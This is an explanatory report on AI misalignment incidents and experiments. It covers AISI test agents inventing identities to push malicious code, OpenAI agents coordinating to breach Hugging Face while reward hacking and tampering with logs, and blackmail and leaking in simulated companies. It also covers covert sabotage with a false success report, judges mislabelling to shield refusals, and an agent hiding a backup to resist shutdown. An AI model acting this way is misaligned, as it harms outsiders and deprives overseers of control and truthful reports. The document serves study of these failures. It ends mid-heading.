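Developers already treat misuse as a present risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

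Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead. The filters also stop legitimate work. Anthropic has tried to reduce this, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version.

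Both versions use the same model, so its goals, if it has any, are presumably the same in both. The safeguards depend on who is asking and why. Vetting customers would be pointless if an AI could be dangerous only by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic argues for vetting on the grounds that a filter cannot reliably detect a user's intent when the same research could produce either a medicine or a poison.

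A precaution is evidence of what a developer believes, but that belief could be mistaken or self-serving. LeCun might say that offering a locked version of a product is a good way to advertise its power. The record so far is consistent with the safeguards helping somewhat. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities, though the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

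### A culprit to arrest

Someone who accepts all this can still reply that misuse differs in kind from loss of control, because a person is responsible for the misuse. Police can arrest that person, courts can punish them, and the threat of punishment may deter others. Banning the spies' accounts cut them off from Claude without needing Claude's agreement. If people lost control of an AI, no such step would work.

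The Common Dreams opinion article *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that US law already covers a person who intentionally hacks into a company, whereas "You can't prosecute software." The article is mainly about agents that attack outsiders unasked, where it is much less clear who broke the law. The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes a similar distinction in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). He considers it worse for an AI to hack a system inadvertently than on instruction, because people might never find out.

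The distinction is sound, but the law reaches fewer of these people than the reply suggests. Anthropic says the 2025 spies worked for a state, whose police are unlikely to arrest them. The operator of a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude returned within days of being banned. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that copies of Artex stayed in circulation after the original disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub. Punishment also comes after the harm, which is tolerable for theft but of little use after a catastrophe. The threat of it would hardly deter the person in Bengio's example who wants to destroy humanity.

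Even if policing worked perfectly, a defender who gave this reply would concede the main point, as Bruiger did: people could use an AI without goals of its own to cause a catastrophe. Under Bengio's broader definition, Claude would count as autonomous in the espionage campaign, but an oracle that advises a poisoner would not. This leaves the defender with the narrower claim that only an AI with goals of its own could escape the control of the people who set it to work.

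## Test agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 test that narrower claim. In each, testers gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise, and some of the agents attacked people or organisations outside it. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and in both incidents they continued for days before the testers noticed.

### Fake identities and a cautious maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In each run, an agent works over many steps on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of these runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

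Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one Mythos agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the 19 actions are weaker evidence of a difference between models than 19 independent ones would be.

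In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run something harmful. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

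According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It used the fake identities to get the code approved, and the code to solve the challenge. The agent in the website example followed the same pattern when it disabled a maintenance script to keep the site running.

AISI lists several reasons for caution, which make the rates a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure the most the models could do, it had switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents open internet access. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the test. But the mistake doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the test. AISI knows of no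 clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the evidence from its analysis so far is mixed. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, the deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real. The agent's belief would have made little difference to the project's users, who would have received the same malicious code.

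### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In the second and much larger incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string. This string, called a flag, proves that the agent succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

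On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The next day, an agent that had decided that its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents used. Other agents found it and answered. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

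The best evidence about the agents' reasons comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

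Many of the transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the investigators had AI assistants do most of the reading. These assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR says the assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it cannot rule out that they lied. An earlier METR risk report also found agents less reliable than human experts. The counts below are therefore estimates. The quotations are firmer evidence, although what a model writes before acting may not fully explain its actions.

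### From solving the task to fooling the scorer

At first the agents wanted to solve their tasks. In the message board's early hours, most messages were about valid solutions. Those messages didn't help agents whose tasks had no valid solution, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

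Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. Any of them could then have submitted its flag and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got its flag. But some had read the academic paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this. They expected it to disqualify any agent that had seen the answer illegitimately.

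This mistaken belief gave the agents a new objective, to convince the scorer that they had solved tasks they couldn't solve. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Agents also tampered with records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the automated scorer.

The agents had never seen the scorer they were trying to fool, so they needed information about how it worked. Some hoped that private data on Hugging Face would include earlier attempts at such tests, with clues about the scoring. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left public. By the next morning agents were getting into the company's systems, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack quickly joined in.

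METR had its AI assistants examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each one with every motive that appeared in its reasoning, so an agent could have several tags.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details of general use | 66 |
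| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The assistants judged that learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30. Most of the attack therefore came from trying to pass the test. The 66 agents that sought generally useful access fit Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, since access to more computers helps with almost any goal. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing.

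Pinker offered the reassurance that a brilliant system would understand what people meant, and these agents often did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected was the one that had found the login details. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Its search found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had done so.

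### Giving up one's own score

Some agents even risked their own results to help the others. The group set out to run experiments on the test's machinery, and a failed experiment would probably leave the agent running it with no chance of passing. In one early case, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and it never reported back. Other agents then posted warnings against repeating the attempt.

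A single agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board but a much larger computing budget, and the founder gave it a file of notes. It sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets had nearly run out and persuade them to volunteer.

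The recruiters' main argument was that a volunteer had little to lose. Many agents had already seen their flags and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated because it thought an experiment would forfeit its chance of passing, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it goes ahead, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain three. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at more than a sixth of its own. Very slight concern for other agents could therefore explain the sacrifices, but an agent with no such concern would have made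 them only if it was doing as it was told.

One agent behaved as if its own task still came first. It had proposed a type of experiment that several others then tried at their own risk. When its turn came, it cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

But self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. METR found few cases of explicit trading and did not notice agents exploiting the group's work without contributing. Agents commonly shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some called this altruistic in their reasoning.

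### When the runs stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's assistants had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why they stopped but thinks some outside process ended them. Work on Hugging Face fell sharply, so there was much less activity to stop by the time the company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One agent that lost its access decided to wait until it was restored, and another posted that its login no longer worked.

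Each agent's goal lasted no longer than its run, but this kind of activity can continue as long as someone keeps starting new agents. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected service after an outage on 4 July. New agents set up another within about a day of the tests restarting. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR mentions a later set of agents that rediscovered the board and took up methods the first ones had developed. The new agents had similar tasks to the old ones and usually ran on the same model, and when a board survived, they could read the earlier agents' messages.

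OpenAI had an early chance to intervene on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. Those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an alert on 19 July, the company began shutting runs down. Four days later it had reportedly stopped every job using that family of models, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

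*Loss of control*, in the sense that matters for a catastrophe, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. OpenAI lost track of these agents while they did their damage, but it could still stop them once it decided to, so it had not lost control in that sense. The incident is therefore only a partial counterexample to the claim that an AI without goals of its own can't escape the people who set it to work. The agents got past the limits on what they could reach, which is a large part of escaping, but they remained on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

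### Did the group choose its own aims?

OpenAI started every run and supplied every task, but nobody there had asked the agents to form a group or to put its success before their own. The agents did both, which is the best argument for calling their goals their own. Some noticed that they had moved away from their assigned tasks. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Another observed, in METR's paraphrase, that its task didn't instruct the agents to help each other. A third gave intellectual value as one reason for doing work that didn't help with its own task.

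A less dramatic explanation is the agents' training. OpenAI trains its agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's attempts at a task and strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. OpenAI wrote in its report, quoted by CyberScoop, that it trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". Agents are more useful when they persist and work with their partners, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI's agents do both.

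Training also rewarded behaviour that OpenAI had not intended. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. The first note between agents dates from May. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, citing a talk by two OpenAI employees, that some training tasks were accidentally impossible. For one task, OpenAI had forgotten to upload a required file. An agent reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a message asking for it. OpenAI believes that agents developed this habit through training with an official collaboration tool. When the company later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication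 had risen sharply as training went on.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this account relies on OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI has some reason to prefer a cause that better training could fix. But the account is embarrassing for the company, since it means OpenAI rewarded the conduct it later had to apologise for. It also explains why agents began using the message board so readily.

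Agents also acted on requests from other agents. One stopped to consider whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. An agent under pressure to risk its own task reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." These agents accepted their goals, rather than choosing them, from other agents that were trying to pass the same test or had accepted goals from agents that were. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

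The common origin of the group's aims in the test suggests that most of them were instrumental goals, however far they had drifted from the original tasks. The organising agent, for instance, was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software under test. When the agents it sent to check found none, it seemed to abandon the attack, though METR notes that it may simply have run out of budget. An agent whose final goal was access to other people's computers would have had no reason to abandon the attack.

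Helping other agents is harder to explain this way, because it sometimes kept the helper from completing its own task. The agents may have come to treat a means as an end, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes. If cooperation regularly led to reward in training, a model could learn to cooperate even when it would get no reward. Helping would then be a final goal, or close to one, that training produced without OpenAI or the agent choosing it.

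A critic could object that no goal would count as self-chosen by this standard. People don't choose their deepest desires either, and Jebari and Lundborg hold that any new desire comes from an existing one or from outside. The objection has some force. If "chose the goal" only means that no person assigned it, the agents did choose the goal of helping other agents. But this still isn't spontaneous goal pursuit, because the agents began work only when OpenAI started them and none kept the goal after its own run ended.

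The behaviour also depended heavily on how the model was set up. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. A model with a settled goal of breaking into computers would probably not change its behaviour so much under different instructions. The result doesn't rule out such a goal, since the ChatGPT software may also leave the model fewer opportunities.

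### The argument over the word "rogue"

News reports widely described OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue. Several experts quickly objected. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated to do it. In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools said that such language deflects some criticism from the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that the agent "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell".

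All three spoke in July, before the detailed investigations came out. METR has since reported that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Cools was therefore wrong to say that the agents followed their instructions, although they did pursue the goal they were given. Shea-Blymyer was right that no person directed the attack, but the word "itself" implies a single agent, when hundreds of agents assigned work to one another.

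John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, that such incidents show an alignment problem, in which an AI achieves its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. Thickstun warned against treating every incident as evidence of rogue AI, and saw no sign of the science-fiction version, in which machines rapidly improve until people can't control them. Thickstun also suspected a sales pitch, because AI companies have always had an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do.

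Schneier told Anadolu that the publicity theory had become hard to sustain because similar behaviour kept turning up elsewhere. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed that Claude models had escaped from test environments on three occasions. IBTimes UK's *'JAN18' and Other Rogue AI Models Teamed up* reports that Anthropic then paused its cybersecurity testing. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, had found the behaviour in models from two developers. These cases weaken the suspicion of a stunt. They don't contradict Thickstun's main point, since Schneier also thinks the agents mean no harm and compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

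In Schneier's favourite example, which comes from outside the laboratory, an Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list. It harmed a stranger to carry out an ordinary request.

The writer Drew Breunig makes the most detailed case against the word in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (2026). He complains that press coverage emphasizes what the agents did and leaves out the people who trained them. OpenAI's job advertisements describe the aim of its agent training as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents. Developers also train models to reason by writing things down. For Breunig, the surprising part of the incident was the channel the agents found. Once they had it, they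 divided up the work and wrote instructions for each other, as their developers had taught them to.

Breunig's account of where the abilities came from is persuasive, and OpenAI's report largely supports it. But training an agent to persist is different from asking it to attack Hugging Face, which nobody did. Breunig's claim that the software followed instructions has the same problem as Cools's remark. Cotra and colleagues found agents that recognised the limits of their task and chose to cross them, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that merely did as it was told. They describe the episode as a misalignment incident, a term that fits better than "rogue" or "obedient" because it leaves open whether the agents had any purpose beyond the test.

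The choice of words may also affect who is held responsible for the damage. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" can thwart such investigations by obscuring how the systems work. An inquiry limited to the agents' behaviour could miss management's decisions.

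OpenAI's decisions deserve attention. It ran tests that included apparently impossible tasks, gave some agents enormous budgets to keep trying, and did not use the monitoring it used elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents still departed from their instructions, but a company can be responsible for an attack that it neither ordered nor wanted.

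If Breunig is right about the causes, the incident is less strange than the headlines suggested and more likely to happen again. Customers pay for persistence, initiative and teamwork, so other developers will train for them too. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone who downloads such a model can run it without ChatGPT's standing instructions or any monitoring.

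## Experiments that take the assigned goal away

Testers gave every agent in the July incidents a task, so the incidents can't show whether the harm depended on the agent having a task. An experiment can test this by removing the assigned goal and keeping the rest of the situation the same. Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025.

### The email agent

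Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. They told each model that a company had bought it to handle email, and let it read the company's messages and send its own. In many runs they also assigned the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) describes the main scenarios. In one, the model learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In another, the company adopts plans that conflict with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asks for confidential documents. Nobody threatens the model in this scenario, and the researchers made clear that refusing would bring no penalty.

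The runs amount to a two-by-two comparison of whether the model has a goal that conflicts with the company's plans and whether it faces replacement. The table combines Salib's figures with the blackmail rates Fortune (2025) gives for individual models.

| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal | All 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes: Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 4% of runs, GPT-4o in 6%, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models in 99 or 100% | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% |
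| No conflicting goal | No blackmail, and one leak in 100 samples from Llama 4 Maverick | Blackmail and leaks at "high rates" |

Some cells measure leaks and others blackmail, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But in the control, with neither a conflict nor a threat, the models had the same access to the company's email and almost never misused it. That result is reassuring, and it fits LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

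A conflicting goal was enough to make models leak documents, even without any threat. The leak rate ranged from 4% to 100%, depending on the model. The models that leaked were serving a goal the researchers had given them, so this is direct evidence that harmful action doesn't require a self-chosen goal.

The most relevant runs are those in which the model faced only the threat of replacement. The researchers assigned it no explicit goal, and the messages it read described a replacement that had the same goals and would perform better. An agent that cared only about its work should not have objected. According to VentureBeat, models blackmailed executives anyway, and some reasoned that self-preservation was critical.

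This shows that harmful action doesn't require an assigned goal that conflicts with the company's. It is weaker evidence that the models had a final goal of surviving, because they still had a job and some cited it as a reason not to be replaced. Claude Opus 4 doubted that its replacement really had the same priorities, and wrote, "If the wipe proceeds, I lose all ability to advance my mandate." In that reasoning, survival is an instrumental goal, as in the coffee argument. The behaviour also wasn't strictly spontaneous, since the researchers started each run and wrote the threat that provoked it.

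### A scenario built to produce blackmail

The blackmail test left the model with only two real options, accepting replacement or trying blackmail. Some of the messages said that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib accepts that many models would have tried persuasion first without those messages, but replies that real systems will also run out of good options. They surely will, but they will seldom also have evidence of an affair to use as blackmail.

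The forum discussion *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Lynch as saying that it took hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and that it was a shock when the same prompts worked on every other leading model. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", meaning policymakers. The 96% is therefore evidence that a model can resort to blackmail, but it isn't an estimate of how often one would.

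Such a search can also distort comparisons between conditions, as the AISI study *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose researchers write 100 versions of a scenario with a threat in it, and a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each. If they run each version 20 times, there is about an 80% chance that the model misbehaves four or more times in at least one version, a rate of at least 20%. If they then remove the threat from that version and run it again, the rate will probably fall to around 5%, and the threat will look like the cause although it made no difference.

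Luck of this kind can't turn 5% into 96%. But a long search may also find details that produce blackmail only in combination, so removing any one of them stops it.

Some models may have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked them to consider whether they were being tested before acting, they misbehaved less in the runs where they thought the scenario was fake, so suspicion seems, if anything, to have lowered the rates of misbehavior.

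Another objection is that the models were role-playing. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a dispute over this. The writer Nostalgebraist thought the scenario was so artificial that blackmail might even be the right response to it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied, in essence, that the company still wouldn't want Claude to resort to blackmail.

Anthropic's later explanation gives the role-play theory considerable support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without examples of agents using tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.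 Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused it.

If the explanation is right, the threat-only result is weak evidence about whether models want to survive. But the explanation doesn't support the claim that an AI must pursue goals of its own to be dangerous. A model that plays a villain while connected to a working email account sends a real threat, and its goal can come from a story as easily as from an instruction.

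### Scoring zero

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. How reassuring this is depends on the training that produced the score.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the AI always behaved well. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples and used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

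*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on training examples that resemble the test, because they can stop the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic used such examples for only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero for blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its low score also depended partly on recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

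### Acting on an objection

That follow-up study looked for new failures in newer models. In several of its scenarios, models worked against their instructions for the sake of something nobody had asked them to protect.

In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove part of a model's ability to examine itself. Gemini has objected that the model will no longer be able to withdraw its consent, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In 19 of 20 runs, Gemini interfered without permission, and in 11 of those it did so secretly. In one run, it made the procedure do nothing and then reported success.

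Most other models also interfered in some runs, but they told the team. Apart from one secret act by Kimi K2.6, the rest showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs. But each model had only 20 runs, so a model that showed no covert sabotage could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

The researchers gave Gemini a position to defend by writing its earlier objections into the message history. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. A model judges whether a second model followed its operator's instructions. The second model refuses on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label is "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence about what the labels were for.

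| Judge | Wrong labels when "non-compliant" would train the refusals away | Wrong labels when "compliant" would be penalised instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

When the researchers let the judges decline to answer, Claude models mostly declined but still gave the wrong label in 4 to 27% of calls. In the original version, which didn't let judges decline, four models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1 to 14% of calls. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these rates aren't a fair ranking of the models.

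No user or operator had asked the judges to protect refusals. In that respect, their behavior is closer to spontaneous goal pursuit than the blackmail is, although the values involved presumably came from Anthropic's training. A judge's work ends after one label, but the effect would last because the label would shape later models. An AI may therefore not need to keep running to have a lasting influence.

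### What resistance to shutdown shows

Self-preservation still appears in the 2026 tests. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini ran as a personal agent with broad permissions and instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the operator began to shut it down, it wrote, "First, I need to back myself up." It published a copy of its memory files and, when the operator objected, kept a hidden one. This is a single case, with no estimate of how often it happens.

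In the Palisade Research test, o3 interfered with its shutdown far less often when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Much of its resistance may therefore have come from uncertainty about whether finishing the maths problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. A sentence in the prompt should not so easily override a strong wish to survive, though it might override a weak one.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that low rates of interference are ambiguous too. A new model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care less about surviving, or it may only have learned not to disrupt any procedure people have set up. They suggest comparing situations where interference would change the outcome with situations where it wouldn't, because only a model that cares about the outcome has a reason to treat the two differently.

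### Routine work at MegaCorp

The security company Irregular removed the threats and the moral dilemmas in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), which describes agents doing ordinary office work at a simulated company, MegaCorp. In the most relevant scenario, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a document the agents had no permission to open. One agent reported that it lacked access and apologised. The agent in charge insisted that it try harder, and the first agent eventually broke into the document system and returned the answer. Neither the user nor the instructions had mentioned hacking.

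Two other scenarios are partly cases of misuse, because a malicious user asked for a harmful result. The agents usually refused, but when they complied, they worked out for themselves how to get past the company's defences.

The instructions probably explain much of the behavior. Irregular had told the agent in charge not to take no for an answer and to have its assistants work creatively around obstacles. Irregular didn't run a comparison without such phrases and gives no rates, so we can't tell how much they contributed. An effect is plausible because Järviniemi and colleagues found that instructions to act independently were among the strongest influences they measured.

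But Irregular argues that companies routinely write prompts like these because they make agents more successful. If so, the prompt may explain this break-in, but similar ones are no less likely elsewhere. Irregular also cites a real coding agent that was trying to stop a web server in February 2026. When it hit a password barrier, it found another way to gain full control of the machine. The July test agents also went around obstacles to finish assigned work, and neither they nor the coding agent needed a motive beyond the task.

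### Measuring what changes behaviour

*Propensity Inference* extends the two-by-two design to twelve factors. Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could, for example, hide a message recommending its replacement. They varied each factor independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted a model in which the log of the odds of misbehaviour is a baseline plus one term for each factor:

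log odds = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Each factor therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, which is odds of 1 to 99. If an assigned goal triples the odds and a conflict doubles them, the odds become 6 to 99, or a rate of about 5.7%.

Assigned goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects. When either had a clear effect, that effect was an increase in misbehaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. These results support the 2025 finding about conflicting goals more than the finding about threats alone.

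Models behaved much the same whether or not the misbehaviour would achieve anything. A model pursuing an outcome should misbehave much less often when doing so would achieve nothing, so the result is some evidence that models were reacting to the more dramatic features of the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they often described an action's likely results less prominently than the conflicts and threats, so models may have missed those results.

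Their data also show how a count of bad actions can mislead. In one scenario, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied unless their goals conflicted with the user's. In those cases, they often failed to send the email. The transcripts show that they often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which looks like sabotage if only unsent emails are counted.

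### Looking for a goal inside the model

Behaviour alone can't establish what a system is trying to do. An agent may fail because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability, and a system with a different goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it for the moment. A model that writes a blackmail email could be trying to avoid being shut down, to carry out its assigned goal, or to continue a story.

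In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's actions with its internal states. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small maze and asked it to reach a marked square one move at a time. It made optimal moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, which could mean that it was pursuing the goal badly or hardly pursuing it.

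To find out, they trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map as the model represented it. The reconstruction was right for roughly 70% of squares, and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An agent that seems to wander may be heading for the right goal using an inaccurate internal map.

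The 58% should be read with some caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real maze also predicted the agent's choices somewhat better than the reconstructed one. And altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers intervened in every layer at once, so they haven't established that the agent steers by the map they decoded.

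In some of the same study's mazes, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. The key could have been a goal the agent had chosen, but the behavior could equally have come from a leftover association. The method works best when researchers already know which goal to look for, as they did here, so finding a goal that nobody assigned would be much harder.

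### How often agents scheme unprompted

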